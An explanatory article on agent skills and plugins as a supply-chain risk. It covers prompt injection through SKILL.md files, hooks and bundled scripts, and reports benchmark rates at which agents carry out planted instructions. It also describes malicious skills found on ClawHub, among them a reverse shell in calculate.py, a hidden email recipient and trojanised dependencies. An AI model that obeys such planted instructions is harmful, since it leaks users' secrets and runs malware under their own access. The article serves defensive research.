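# Agent Skills and Plugins as a Supply-Chain Risk: Sandboxing and Host-Controlled Access

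## What skills and plugins are, and whose access they use

An agent skill is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts and reference files, that extends what an AI agent can do. An agent is a language model that a program, called the host, runs in a loop so that the model can use tools such as a shell, a browser or an email account. Hosts such as Claude Code, Cursor and OpenAI's Codex load the skills and carry out the model's tool calls. A plugin is a package that bundles skills with other components. People find both on registries, also called marketplaces, and often install them with a single command, much as programmers install code libraries.

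Like those libraries, skills and plugins carry what security specialists call supply-chain risk. Whoever wrote a package, or has since gained control of it, has a foothold in the working environment of everyone who installed it. The potential harm depends largely on what the package can access, and in many set-ups it can access whatever the agent can.

### The skill format

Anthropic introduced the Agent Skills format on 16 October 2025 in *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills*, with support in Claude Code from the start, and released it as an open standard on 18 December. Several dozen agent products have since adopted it, including GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI, according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026).

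The Agent Skills *Specification* requires one file, SKILL.md. The file opens with a header that must give a name of at most 64 characters and a description of at most 1,024, covering what the skill does and when to use it. The body follows and contains the instructions, in ordinary prose with no restrictions on format. A skill can also have three optional subfolders: "scripts" for code the agent can run, "references" for further documentation, and "assets" for templates, images and data files. In Anthropic's example, a PDF skill, the main file points to a separate document on filling in forms, and a Python script extracts the form fields from a PDF.

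The header's optional fields include a free-text compatibility note, where an author might mention that the skill needs internet access, and an experimental list of tools to approve in advance. The specification has no rules on permissions or isolation.

### Plugins and Agent Plugins 1.0.0

Claude Code has its own plugin format. A plugin can contain skills, specialised sub-agents, hooks, MCP servers, language servers and background monitors, according to Anthropic's *Plugins reference*. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to an agent through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to outside systems. It may run on the user's machine or elsewhere. A hook is a command that the host runs automatically at a set moment, such as the start of a session or the end of a file edit, without the model having to call it. According to Anthropic's documentation, installing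 a plugin also installs any other plugins it declares as dependencies, so a user who approves one plugin may get several.

Other hosts developed their own layouts, so authors ended up maintaining several copies of the same package. Agent Plugins 1.0.0 is an attempt at a shared format. Maintainers from Amazon, Cursor, Microsoft, OpenAI and Vercel published it on 6 August 2026, and Google announced the same day that it was joining them. Anthropic is not in the group. Apache Magpie, which distributes its skills to many hosts, was shipping both the new manifest and host-specific ones that month because no single manifest worked everywhere.

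A conforming plugin is a directory with a small manifest called plugin.json, a folder of skills, and a file that configures MCP servers. *From Skills and Tools to Portable Agent Plugins* (Kirschner, 2026) gives the example of a deployment assistant. Its skill describes how an organisation prepares a release and rolls it back safely, and its MCP server connects the agent to the deployment platform. Only skills and MCP servers are portable. Hooks go into a host-specific folder that other hosts ignore. Kirschner, a core maintainer, explains that hooks and similar components do not yet have consistent meanings or security models across hosts.

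The Agent Plugins specification also leaves permissions to each host, which it calls a "client". A plugin's manifest may contain ten top-level fields. Nine identify and describe the package (name, version, author, licence and so on), and the tenth holds data for particular hosts. None is for listing what the plugin needs to access. An author can't declare permissions by adding a top-level "permissions" field, because a conforming host must report an unknown field and otherwise ignore it.

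The specification's path rules require a host to refuse any packaged file whose path leads outside the plugin's own directory. These rules cover only the files that come with the package. In the specification's words, they "do not sandbox a plugin subprocess", so they don't limit what a bundled server can open once it is running. The host also chooses which environment variables a plugin's server inherits. Developers often keep passwords and access keys in those variables, so the same plugin may start with the user's cloud credentials under one host and without them under another.

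In *Agent Plugins package your skills, tools, and more*, Google engineers Hou, Wang and Blount (2026) acknowledge that version 1 has no permission model, sandboxing requirements or provenance checks. They defend the choice on the grounds that a code editor, a command-line tool and a managed company platform have different obligations to their users. That is a reasonable argument against imposing one approval screen on all of them, but a much weaker one against adding a field in which authors state what their package needs. Li and colleagues point out that a host may confine a skill to a sandbox, but neither the user nor an auditing tool can judge whether the confinement is adequate, because the skill's author never had to state what the skill requires.

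### Ambient authority and the confused deputy

Operating systems mostly decide access by account. When a program tries to open a file by name, the system checks whether the account the program runs under may read it. Code running under that account can therefore read any of the account's readable files whose names it knows or can guess, even if nobody gave it those files for the task. This is called ambient authority, and it explains most of the danger in an installed package. Without a sandbox, a script in a PDF skill can open the user's SSH keys, the files that log a developer in to other machines, as easily as it opens the PDF. Anthropic warns in its documentation that plugins can "execute arbitrary code on your machine with your user privileges".

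A package can also use this authority without running any code of its own, by getting a program that already has it to act. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) gives the classic example, from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler in a system directory called SYSX, and users who ran it could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on how people used the programming language, and the staff gave it permission to write to files in SYSX so it could store them. SYSX also held the company's billing records. When a user named the billing file as the place for the debugging output, the operating system confirmed that the compiler could write there and let it overwrite the records.

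It is hard to say which line of code was at fault. The compiler could have refused to write debugging output into SYSX, but some users might have legitimate access to that directory. It could have refused the billing file by name, but other files there were sensitive too, and someone would have had to extend the list whenever a new one appeared. The output code was correct when the programmers wrote it, and became wrong when the compiler later gained a second source of authority. The compiler then had both the user's permissions and the company's, and it could not specify which it was using when it opened a file. Such a program is a confused deputy, because someone who lacks an authority can trick it into using its own on their behalf. Hardy's proposed remedy was the capability, an unforgeable reference that names a resource and grants permission to use it.

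An agent on a developer's laptop is in much the same position as the compiler. It has the user's access to files, accounts and networks, and it takes directions from both the user and the skills the user has installed. A skill's author has no right to read the user's keys, but can write an instruction asking the agent, which can read them, to do so. A malicious script needs no deputy because it runs with the user's access itself. The two routes call for different defences, because a check that catches a suspicious script may miss a harmful instruction written in English.

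### Prompt injection

Prompt injection confuses this deputy with text from an untrusted source that the model follows as if it were an instruction from its user. It works because a language model receives the user's request, the skill's instructions and any web page the agent has fetched as a single stream of text. Li and colleagues compare this with a similar weakness in databases, which parameterised queries fixed by sending commands and values through separate channels, so that text typed into a form cannot become a command. Agent skills have no separate channel for data, so a host has no structural basis for refusing to treat retrieved text as an instruction.

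Malicious instructions are harder to detect in a skill than in, say, an email. An email that the user wants summarised should not contain instructions for the agent, so developers can train a model to be wary of one that does. A SKILL.md file consists of instructions, and the user installed it so that the agent would follow them. The test is therefore whether each instruction fits the skill's stated purpose. Red Hat (2026) says in a guide for plugin maintainers that no automated check can determine this and that people have to read the skill files.

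The Agent Skills specification covers when a host loads a skill's text, but not how much weight the model should give that text. Li and colleagues hold that the specification gives an active skill the standing of operator instructions, which a model is built not to set aside at a user's later request, but it contains no such rule. The weight depends on the host and the model, and Li and colleagues themselves report that models respond differently to identical attacks.

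A plugin written without malicious intent can also give attackers a way to control an agent. Red Hat describes a flaw that the security firm Pluto Security found in Hookify, a plugin in Anthropic's official marketplace. Hookify read rule files from whatever project the user had open and passed their contents to the model through a trusted channel, so anyone who could plant a file in a shared project could steer the agent. Pluto Security tried five texts written to look like ordinary project conventions, and the model, Claude Opus 4.6, leaked local secrets every time, though five attempts on one model are too few to establish a failure rate. Anthropic closed the report, saying the software was working as designed. It reasoned that a user who accepts the dialog about trusting a directory has also trusted the instructions inside it, but few users are likely to have understood the dialog that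 way.

### Three designs compared

Earlier packages for extending a language model had less access. ChatGPT plugins, which OpenAI ran from 2023 until April 2024, executed entirely on the provider's servers. Each had a typed list of operations, and the model could call only those. MCP followed in November 2024 and kept typed operations, but allowed servers to run locally under the user's account. (OpenAI now uses the word "plugin" for a newer format based on MCP.) Skills replaced the typed list with prose. The table summarizes Li and colleagues' assessment.

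| | ChatGPT plugins | MCP servers | Agent skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the code runs | On the provider's servers | On a remote server, or on the user's machine | In a managed environment or on the user's machine, depending on the host |
| What the author supplies | A typed list of operations | Typed tools with prose descriptions | Free-form instructions and any scripts |
| Force of the declared limits | Binding: unlisted operations are out of reach | Limit what the host can request, not what the server does with files and networks | No binding declaration |
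| Approval | For each conversation | At installation; further prompts are up to the host | Once, at installation, for all later sessions |
| Review before publication | Mandatory | Not mandatory | Not mandatory on the major community marketplaces |

Li and colleagues give ChatGPT plugins the best mark on every security property in their comparison, which is a little generous. A plugin's typed reply could not give the model new operations, but the model still read the text in it, and that text could influence which operations the model called. The plugin's provider also received any data the model sent to it. However, the plugin's code could not reach the user's own files and credentials, and neither of the later designs guarantees that protection.

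The safer design also failed to become popular. Authors had to write a formal interface description, the plugins could only make remote calls, and nobody could use them to teach a model a multi-step procedure. Skills removed all three limits, which also removed much of the security.

The last column of the table covers a wide range of deployments. Pluto Security points out that the same SKILL.md runs in a sandbox on Anthropic's API and with full local privileges in Claude Code. Claude Code has since added optional modes that isolate files and network access. Its cloud sessions run in separate virtual machines, where Anthropic says a proxy handles authentication and the sandbox holds only a credential of limited scope. Whether a skill can read a user's keys therefore depends on the host and its settings. Review also varies. Anthropic, for example, runs automated safety screening on submissions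 to its community marketplace.

### The threat model

The attacker may be a publisher. According to Li and colleagues, no marketplace requires a verified identity to publish, so a malicious publisher can pick any name, inflate the download count, and change the package after people have installed it.

Other attackers take over an honest publisher's account or code repository, which lets them reach everyone who already uses the package. Red Hat concludes from this that plugin security amounts to repository security, because users are only as safe as the process that delivers new code to them.

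An attacker can influence the agent without modifying the package. A skill may tell the agent to fetch a web page, install a library from a public registry such as PyPI or npm, or connect to a remote MCP server, and whoever controls that page, library or server can change what it delivers at any time. Someone reviewing the package won't notice the change, because the package itself stays the same.

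All of these attackers want the agent to act against its user. They may want to run code on the user's machine, send out data the user has not agreed to share, change how the agent behaves in later sessions, or divert it while the user believes it is doing the job it was given. Li and colleagues also assume that the attackers cannot alter the model or its training, break cryptography or force anyone to install a particular skill, and that they start with no access to the machine beyond what the package obtains. The threat model excludes flaws in the operating system and attacks on the model provider.

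The defender can read a package before installing it, turn on whatever isolation the host offers, and monitor the agent's file and network activity. Even a careful reading cannot reveal everything an agent will do with the package's contents across all the requests its users might make.

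## How an installed skill comes to act

An installed skill is a folder on a disk that does nothing until a host or a model reads it. There are several steps between its publication and its first action on a user's machine. The publisher writes the text or code that drives nearly all of these steps, and the model has no control over some of them.

### From the registry into the prompt

Someone has to find a skill before it can be installed. Registries often rank search results with an embedding model, which turns the query and each skill's text into lists of numbers. The closer a skill's numbers are to the query's, the higher it scores. Publishers write the text, so they can tune it to score higher. Saha, Faghih and Feizi (2026) measured the effect of such tuning in *Under the Hood of SKILL.md*, using 100 skills from ClawHub, the registry for the personal-assistant agent OpenClaw, in five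 categories such as email and travel. A search program added about twenty tokens (words or fragments of words) to each SKILL.md, choosing them to raise the file's score for its category. With one of OpenAI's embedding models, the altered file outscored the original 86% of the time, and it reached the top ten in 80% of cases when ranked against twenty skills from the same category.

The top-ten figure is weak evidence, because a skill placed at random among twenty others would reach the top ten about half the time. The top-three result shows a large effect, with altered skills getting there in 56% of cases, compared with about 14% by chance. That share fell to between 14% and 24% when the researchers tuned the text on a different embedding model from the one that did the ranking, so attackers need feedback from the registry they are targeting.

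Ranking by downloads puts new skills at a disadvantage, at least where the download counts are genuine. Saha and colleagues also tested a ranking formula modelled on ClawHub's, which gives credit for downloads. Altered versions of new skills, starting from zero downloads, won 94% of comparisons at launch and 40% an hour later. *Surviving the Router* (2026) extends the attack by jointly tuning a skill to rank first in retrieval and to get its payload run. The attack still worked after the experimenters added 780 similar skills as competition.

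When several skills could do the job, the agent's model chooses between them, largely by their descriptions. Saha and colleagues gave an agent two copies of the same skill, one with an extra sentence in its description. That sentence was an exaggeration of what the skill could do, an instruction to prefer it, a claim that it was actively maintained or an assurance that it was safe. Each of four models (GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3-235B) made 2,000 choices, covering 100 skills, the four kinds of sentence and five user requests per skill. On average, the models picked the copy with the extra sentence 77.6% of the time. Exaggerations and direct instructions worked best.

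When two skills do the same thing, only the wording of their descriptions can affect the agent's choice, which is about the easiest case for an attacker. A real competitor may do more than the attacker's skill, or the user may have asked for it by name. The result does apply to an attacker who copies a popular skill and republishes it with a more persuasive description.

Installing a skill usually means copying its folder into place. After that, some of the publisher's words can reach the model in every session, even if no one uses the skill. According to Anthropic's *Agent Skills* documentation, the host loads each skill's name and description at startup and puts them in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's messages. Claude Code limits the whole list to 1% of the text the model can take in at once. If the list is too long, Claude Code drops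 the descriptions of the least-used skills first, so a forgotten skill's description may be dropped when many skills are installed but stay in the prompt when few are.

A description can do more than advertise. Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026), in *Skill-Inject*, tested agents on skills with a harmful instruction planted in the body, and then planted a supporting sentence in the description as well. Averaged over three models, the share of runs in which the agent carried out the instruction rose from 38.7% to 52.8%. Where the system prompt warned against the action, it rose from 26.1% to 43.7%, which undid most of the warning's effect. (These figures are from the paper's table. Its text gives slightly smaller gains.)

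### From activation to running code

The model receives the rest of the skill only on activation, when the user types the skill's name or a request matches its description. On some hosts, code in the skill runs before the model receives this text. A SKILL.md file for Claude Code can contain specially marked shell commands. On activation, the host runs them, inserts their output into the text and passes the result to the model. Anthropic gives the example of a skill for summarising a programmer's latest changes, which reaches the model with those changes already inserted.

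These commands are useful, but the publisher chooses them, and the model receives only their output after they have run, so it cannot refuse them. A setting disables these commands in skills from users, projects and plugins. Anthropic recommends it mainly for centrally managed installations, where individual users cannot turn the commands back on.

The body of SKILL.md then enters the conversation and stays there for the rest of the session. When Claude Code condenses a long conversation, it re-attaches up to 5,000 tokens from the start of each recently used skill. An instruction in a slide-making skill can still be in the model's context an hour later, when the user is working on payroll.

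A skill's header can also list tools that the publisher approves in advance. In Claude Code, these tools need no further permission during the turn that invokes the skill, and the approval ends with the user's next message. If a skill comes with a project, the list takes effect once the user accepts the dialog about trusting the folder. Anthropic warns that such a skill "can grant itself broad tool access".

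If the instructions call for a bundled script, the model runs it through the shell and gets back only what the script prints. Anthropic presents this as efficient, and it is, because even a very long program takes up no room in the conversation. But in ordinary use the model also runs code it has not read. It can open the file first, but models often don't. Schmotz and colleagues compared harmful actions written out in SKILL.md with the same kind of action placed in a script. Ambiguous actions succeeded 71.8% of the time in a script and 53.8% in SKILL.md, while flagrantly harmful ones succeeded 62.8% of the time in a script and 53.7% in SKILL.md. In many of the script cases, the model had not checked the script before running it.

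A skill can download more software through either its instructions or its scripts. The sandbox on Anthropic's API prevents this, but in Claude Code a skill has the same network access as any other program on the computer. It can install libraries its publisher chooses from public registries, along with the libraries those depend on.

Plugins can also act through hooks. Anthropic's *Hooks reference* lists more than thirty events that can trigger a hook, including the moment before each tool call. A plugin's hooks are active whenever the plugin is enabled. A skill can also define hooks in its header, and these stay active from when the skill is invoked until the session ends. The host passes each hook the details of the event, such as the exact command the agent is about to run, so a hook on every tool call can monitor much of what the agent does.

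According to Anthropic's *Claude Code power user customization*, hooks run shell commands with the user's permissions and can be used to automate approvals. A hostile plugin might therefore answer some permission requests in the user's place. Administrators can block plugin hooks, except those from plugins they have made compulsory.

### The code path and the instruction path

*MalSkillBench* (2026) sorts malicious content by whether it is in the metadata, the instructions or the scripts. Who or what performs the harmful act matters more when designing a defence.

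On the code path, a skill acts through a script, a hook or one of Claude Code's pre-run commands, which runs as a process with the user's ambient authority. The model at most starts the program, and its good judgement has no effect on what the program does after that.

On the instruction path, the model does the harm itself with tools it already has permission to use, so the package need not contain any hostile code. One test case in *Skill-Inject* is a skill for making presentations that includes an instruction, deep in its list of design principles, to back up each edited file to a central server. The agent composes the upload and sends it. The wording of the instruction doesn't show whether this is a legitimate backup to a server run by the user's company or a leak of a confidential document to an attacker's server.

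A skill's prose goes to a model that can turn a sentence into any action its tools allow. The publisher doesn't have to know which tools those are. A request to send a copy to the archive might become a shell command on one machine and an email on another. An ordinary software library's documentation, by contrast, cannot do anything to the machine on its own, so a reviewer who fully understood the code of the library and its dependencies would know what the library could do.

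Coding agents now read library documentation, and attackers have planted instructions there too. A model can ignore instructions in documentation, but skills are meant to be followed. In a stronger kind of defence, the host fixes the agent's plan from the user's request before the agent reads anything untrusted. Schmotz and colleagues point out that skills defeat this as well, because they supply new instructions while the agent is running.

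A skill's instructions and scripts also give it access to different things. Suppose the agent can send email through an MCP server that runs elsewhere and stores the password there. A script on the user's machine may find no password to steal, but an instruction can have the agent send the message. The instruction works only if the model follows it at every step, and each step is a tool call that the host can inspect. A running script accesses files and networks without going through the host's tool calls.

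Many attacks combine written instructions with bundled scripts, using a few innocent-looking sentences to trigger a script. Researchers have paid more attention to the instructions, and *MalSkillBench* describes threats in bundled scripts as comparatively under-studied.

### The math-calculator skill

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, a study of malicious skills in public registries, open with a skill called math-calculator. Its description offers help with arithmetic. At line 32 of its script, calculate.py, is a reverse shell, which is code that connects the victim's computer to the attacker's server and lets the attacker type commands on the victim's machine. (One sentence of the paper places the code in a skill.md file, but the caption to the figure gives the script and the line number.)

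Suppose a user installs this skill for Claude Code. The folder is placed in the skills directory, and nothing else happens until the next session starts, when the skill's description is added to the system prompt. The description is accurate but incomplete. Some days later, the user asks for a loan repayment to be calculated. The request matches the description, so the model reads SKILL.md, finds the instruction to run calculate.py with the user's numbers, and prepares the command.

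If the host asks for permission, the user sees a request to run a script called calculate.py, which is what they would expect from a calculator skill. The host may not ask at all if the skill's header has approved the script in advance.

The script runs under the user's account and opens the connection at line 32. It connects outwards because firewalls generally block unsolicited incoming connections but allow most outgoing traffic. The attacker now has a command line with the user's own access, which Liu and colleagues describe as full interactive access to the machine. On a developer's laptop, this can include source code, SSH keys and cloud credentials. The attacker can also use the command line to install something more permanent. None of this is visible to the model, which receives only what the script prints. If the script prints the right repayment, the user has no reason to be suspicious.

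The model could have prevented this only before it ran the script, by opening a file it did not need to open and recognising what line 32 was for. Once the script was running, only something outside the model could help. For instance, a sandbox without network access would have let the script calculate the sum but blocked the connection.

### A skill that chooses the dependencies

An installed skill can make an agent download malicious code from elsewhere, so the skill's own package doesn't have to contain any. SentinelOne's *When Your AI Coding Plugin Starts Picking Your Dependencies* describes a demonstration by the security company's researchers. A harmless-looking plugin from an unofficial marketplace includes a skill for managing dependencies, the outside libraries a project relies on. When the developer asks the agent to install a common Python library, the skill redirects the installation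 to a source the attacker controls, and the agent puts a trojanised copy into the project.

The developer has little chance of noticing, because the library loads without errors and the usual example code works. The hidden part can steal secrets, watch traffic or stay inactive until something triggers it.

This attack starts on the instruction path and finishes on the code path. Someone who checked only the plugin would find advice about where to get a library, which is what a dependency skill is supposed to contain. The plugin stays enabled across sessions, so it can redirect the next installation too. SentinelOne compares the effect to a compromise of the package manager. Uninstalling the plugin would leave the trojanised library in the project, and if the project's files recorded its source, colleagues might install it as well.

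### How often agents comply

Researchers have planted instructions in large numbers of skills to measure how often agents follow them, since a single demonstration can show only that an agent did so once.

Schmotz and colleagues built *Skill-Inject* from 23 skills and 202 pairings of a planted instruction with a user's task. In 76 pairings, the instruction is one no agent should ever follow, such as wiping the file system or encrypting the user's documents and sending off the password. In the other 126, whether an agent should follow the instruction depends on the circumstances, as with the backup line. Each model ran in its maker's host (Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex or Google's Gemini CLI). The table shows how often the models carried out the flagrantly harmful instructions. For the right-hand column, the researchers tried each instruction at five different places in the same file and counted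 a success if any of the placements worked.

| Model | Single run | At least one success in five positions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.5% | 8.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.9% | 19.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.3% | 38.9% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 42.7% | 61.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 42.7% | 63.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.3% | 66.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.2% | 72.2% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 68.3% | 75.0% |

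The columns cover different subsets of the instructions, so they are only roughly comparable. Still, the line's position in the file made a considerable difference for most models, while changing the user's task made no significant difference. This helps an attacker, who can choose the position but not the task.

For context-dependent instructions, the rates ranged from 41% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 79% for Gemini 3 Flash. Many of those runs are hard to call failures, because nothing told the agent that the upload was forbidden. Schmotz and colleagues repeated the tests with a policy in the system prompt that either prohibited or approved the action. Across the three models compared this way, the agent acted in 46.8% of runs with no policy, 43.1% with explicit approval and 26.1% with a prohibition. The models were slightly less likely to act with approval than with no policy, which suggests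 that their behaviour depended on how suspicious the text looked and only slightly on what the operator had permitted.

Malicious instructions written by hand have had mixed results. In *SkillJect*, Jia, Liao and colleagues (2026) ran malicious skills from public sources with four agents, which refused or ignored most of the planted instructions. So they automated the writing. Their system hides the harmful action in a helper script and adds instructions that make the script look like part of the normal workflow. A test agent tries the skill, a third agent reads the log to find what went wrong, and the system rewrites the instructions until the test agent runs the script or the budget is used up. The system used GPT-3.5-Turbo, a weak and long-outdated model, for the rewriting.

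On 100 ClawHub skills in Claude Code, the attack succeeded an average of 80.7% of the time across four models: 97.2% for GLM-4.7, 94.7% for MiniMax-M2.1, 83.8% for GPT-5-mini and 47.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. With the same clean skills and malicious scripts as *Skill-Inject*, the automated instructions succeeded 69.1% of the time and the handwritten ones 32.3%. Jia and colleagues counted an attack as successful whenever the agent ran the helper script, even if it caused no harm, because the damage would depend on each installation's permissions and network access.

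They also report that malicious commands written openly into SKILL.md scored 0% on every model. I would not read this as a success for refusal.

 

The paper defines success as running the helper script. The open version contains no helper script, so the zero may partly reflect that definition. Schmotz and colleagues tested other models and found that agents followed flagrantly harmful text more than half the time.

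*Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest attack success rates. The researchers took 471 attack commands from a standard library for security testing and had six language models each write an innocent-sounding description of every command, producing 2,826 skill files. Every file presented its command as a required preliminary step. The researchers then asked two agents, Gemini CLI running Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen Code running Qwen3-Coder-Plus, to build a simple web app. The reported success rate was 95.5% to 96.1% for Gemini CLI and 71.6% to 74.0% for Qwen Code, depending on how the researchers corrected the automated verdicts.

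These percentages mostly measure what the agents said they would do. A run counted as a success if the agent announced that it would execute the command, and the researchers could confirm execution in one of 5,629 runs. They attribute the low number to the test set-up, which cut each run off after 120 seconds and restricted what the agent could write. That is plausible, but it doesn't show how many of the announced commands the agents would have executed. In one of the paper's transcripts, Qwen Code notes that it is supposed to run the step, reads the script and decides not to run it.

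The Qwen figure is also less certain than its narrow range suggests. Three small language models judged the transcripts, and their separate judgments gave rates of 22%, 72% and 95%. A human check of the disputed cases supports a rate of about 71%. Both agents ran with every action approved in advance, so the results describe unsupervised use.

Only 112 runs (1.99%) contained an explicit refusal on safety grounds. In most of the other runs where the attack failed, the agent overlooked the planted step or mentioned it and moved on. Qwen Code also declined the step 74 times as irrelevant to a web app, without calling it dangerous. It may be worth encouraging agents to decline irrelevant steps, since an agent can notice that a step is unrelated to its task even when it can't tell that the step is malicious.

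Stronger models are better at resisting attacks, at least those that use a single poisoned skill. On a subset of 30 skills, Jia and colleagues got their script to run 28.7% of the time with GPT-5.4 and 29.2% with Claude Opus 4.6, compared with over 90% for three of the four other recent models they tried. But *Stealth Apart, Harm Together* (2026), which spread the harm over several skills so that each looked acceptable by itself, reports attack success rates of 80.6% and 76.5% on the same two models. The tests differ too much to compare directly, but they suggest that the lower rates depended on the models having one suspicious item to notice.

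A model that resists ordinary prompt injection can still be vulnerable to attacks through skills. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in one of Anthropic's coding tests, but it ran nearly three in ten of the scripts in *SkillJect*. Newer models resist ordinary prompt injection better. According to The Decoder, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5 in a test by the security firm Gray Swan, down from 5.5% against Opus 4.8. Some of that progress may extend to skill files, but Opus 4.6's results are a reason to wait for a test with skill files before assuming it does.

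More capable models don't always resist prompt injection better. In *INFUSE* (2026), a general benchmark of prompt injection, attacks succeeded in 26.3% of runs against GPT-5 and 8.4% against the smaller GPT-5-Nano. The rate for Claude Haiku 4.5 was also 8.4%, but its score on the user's actual tasks fell from 75.0% to 52.6% under attack, so an attacker who can't take control of an agent may still stop it from doing its work.

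### What refusal is worth

Models stop some attacks by refusing, and some models are much more resistant than others. The method that got its script run 97% of the time with GLM-4.7 succeeded 29% of the time with GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Using a more resistant model reduces the risk for a user who must install an unfamiliar skill.

Each skill in that test came with one task, so the 29% figure is the share of the attacker's skills that worked, not the risk from any one skill. An attacker who tests skills beforehand can publish only the ones that work. This testing doesn't require the victim's model. Skills that Jia and colleagues refined on GLM-4.7 alone still succeeded 35.8% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared with 47.0% for skills refined on Sonnet itself.

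Hooks and pre-run commands execute without going through the model, so a better model cannot refuse them. Other attacks do go through the model, but it lacks the information to recognise them. However good it becomes at detecting malice, it cannot tell from the text of a backup instruction whether the server belongs to the user's company. Someone has to tell it which servers do or, better, the host has to block servers that don't. Schmotz and colleagues reach much the same view and recommend giving each skill only the access it needs and requiring separate authorisation for actions that have outside effects.

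A refusal rate also measures only how often an attack gets through, not how much it can do afterwards. When the model runs calculate.py, the attacker gets the same access to the user's files whether the model refuses one time in ten or nine.

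## What attackers have published

Researchers wrote the hostile skills in those tests. In the last days of January 2026, attackers began uploading large numbers of their own hostile skills to ClawHub. At the time, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish there.

### The ClawHavoc campaign

In *ClawHavoc* (2026), the security company Koi checked all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and judged 341 of them malicious. An OpenClaw agent helped with the audit, and the researcher Oren Yomtov validated each finding. Koi attributed 335 of the malicious skills to a single campaign, which got its name from the report.

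These skills posed as tools that people were likely to search for. Koi counted 111 for cryptocurrency, 57 for YouTube and 34 for Polymarket, a prediction market. Another 29 had names a user might type by mistake when looking for ClawHub's own command-line program. The documentation looked professional, but its "Prerequisites" section claimed that users had to install a helper program first.

The helper program was malware. Windows users got a trojan that records keystrokes, inside a password-protected archive that antivirus software could not inspect. Mac users got a command to paste into their terminal, which downloaded Atomic Stealer. Criminals can rent Atomic Stealer on Telegram for $500 to $1,000 a month. It collects passwords from the Mac's keychain and browsers, as well as SSH keys, Telegram sessions and data from more than 60 cryptocurrency wallets.

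The other six malicious skills worked differently. Two were Polymarket tools with a backdoor hidden in working code, so an ordinary market search opened a connection to the attacker, much as math-calculator did. Three used a fake login tool. The last posed as a weather skill and sent the attacker OpenClaw's settings file, which can hold the keys to paid AI services.

*ClawHavoc*, by the antivirus company Antiy's response team (Antiy CERT), traces the first malicious upload to 27 January. On 31 January, seven accounts published 386 malicious skills, 354 of them from one account. By 5 February, Antiy had counted 1,184 malicious packages from 12 accounts. Its total is larger than Koi's because it covers everything ever uploaded to ClawHub, including packages the site had already removed. Dividing that total by the 3,498 skills left after the clean-up therefore wouldn't give the share of skills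 that were malicious.

Two of the 12 accounts uploaded 90% of Antiy's packages. Of the 703 malicious skills that *MalSkillBench* collected from public sources, two accounts supplied 81%, and 86.3% used fake prerequisites to deliver the attack. Counts of malicious skills in this period therefore mostly reflect how many copies a few publishers uploaded. Koi's total rose to 824 by 16 February, when ClawHub had more than 10,700 skills.

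The sources differ on who carried out the fake installation steps. Koi and Antiy describe a user who downloads the program or pastes the command. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes instructions that the agent follows. Both are possible with the same text, but they need different defences, because a sandbox around the agent does not restrict a command that the user runs in a separate terminal.

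### Malicious skills confirmed by running them

ClawHavoc was one campaign on one registry. The math-calculator example comes from a study by Liu and colleagues, who looked for malicious skills more widely. In January 2026 they collected 98,380 skills from skills.rest and skillsmp.com, two community registries that index skills hosted on GitHub.

The researchers first searched the instructions and scripts for 14 suspicious patterns, such as reading stored passwords or running code from a remote server. A language model, GPT-5.2, helped judge the prose. This left 4,287 candidates. The researchers ran each one several times in an isolated container with fake passwords and keys, and recorded its network traffic, file access and system calls. Of these, 762 did something suspicious, such as sending out the fake keys or contacting an address their documentation did not mention. Two researchers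 independently reviewed those 762 and confirmed 157 as malicious, 0.16% of the original collection. Most of the rejected ones were legitimate tools that handle sensitive material, such as password managers and network security testing programs.

The count of 157 is a minimum. Each run lasted at most 60 seconds, so the test would have missed any attack that waited longer. The researchers rechecked a sample of 413 unconfirmed candidates and found that 1.9% were attacks they had missed, while 93.2% contained triggers that had not fired during the test. The paper does not establish how many of those triggers were malicious. If all of them were, the true share of malicious skills would be about 4%, though much of that code may be harmless.

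The confirmed skills fell mainly into two types, which correspond roughly to the code path and the instruction path. The 110 that Liu and colleagues call Data Thieves download and run outside code, and many also collect passwords and keys. The 16 Agent Hijackers try to override the agent's instructions. Eight skills did both, and the other 23 did neither.

An email skill from the study simply told the agent to add the attacker as a hidden recipient on messages, without asking the user or mentioning it. Another skill, for the messaging service Slack, banned the agent from using its tool for asking the user questions. A third copied a legitimate presentation skill almost word for word and added three lines that called a "backup" script, which uploaded the user's files to an outside server. *Skill-Inject* used much the same trick as a test case, so that benchmark is closer to real attacks than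 it may look.

A few skills attacked the host. One used hooks to monitor the agent's tool calls and send the results out. Another routed the agent's requests to Anthropic's models through the attacker's server, where the attacker could read every prompt and document in those requests.

Liu and colleagues report that 84.2% of the individual weaknesses they labelled were in SKILL.md files and 8.5% were in scripts. They take this as evidence that the main danger is in natural language. But SKILL.md files can also contain commands, and patterns that manipulate the agent through its instructions made up 33.1% of the weaknesses. Much of the rest was conventional malicious code, or commands to fetch it, written into a text file.

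One publisher accounted for 85 of the 157 skills (54.1%). Each imitated a different brand, but all contained the same 26 lines, including an assurance that the user's credentials were never transmitted. The study's averages therefore largely reflect one operation. Of all the confirmed skills, 115 did something a reader could not have inferred from their public descriptions.

The registries removed or de-indexed all 157 skills after the researchers reported them. This gives some support to the classification, since the maintainers reviewed the cases themselves. However, a maintainer has little to lose by dropping a skill that security researchers have called malicious. De-indexing does not remove copies that people have already installed.

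### Attacks after the first clean-up

ClawHub responded to the February reports by adding automated screening. Unit 42 examined the marketplace between February and May 2026 and reported in June on five malicious skills that the site had not blocked. Two promised help with the trading site TradingView and used the same fake prerequisites as ClawHavoc, but with a new server and a different password stealer. A third delivered Atomic Stealer from the original campaign's server, which was still working more than three months after its exposure.

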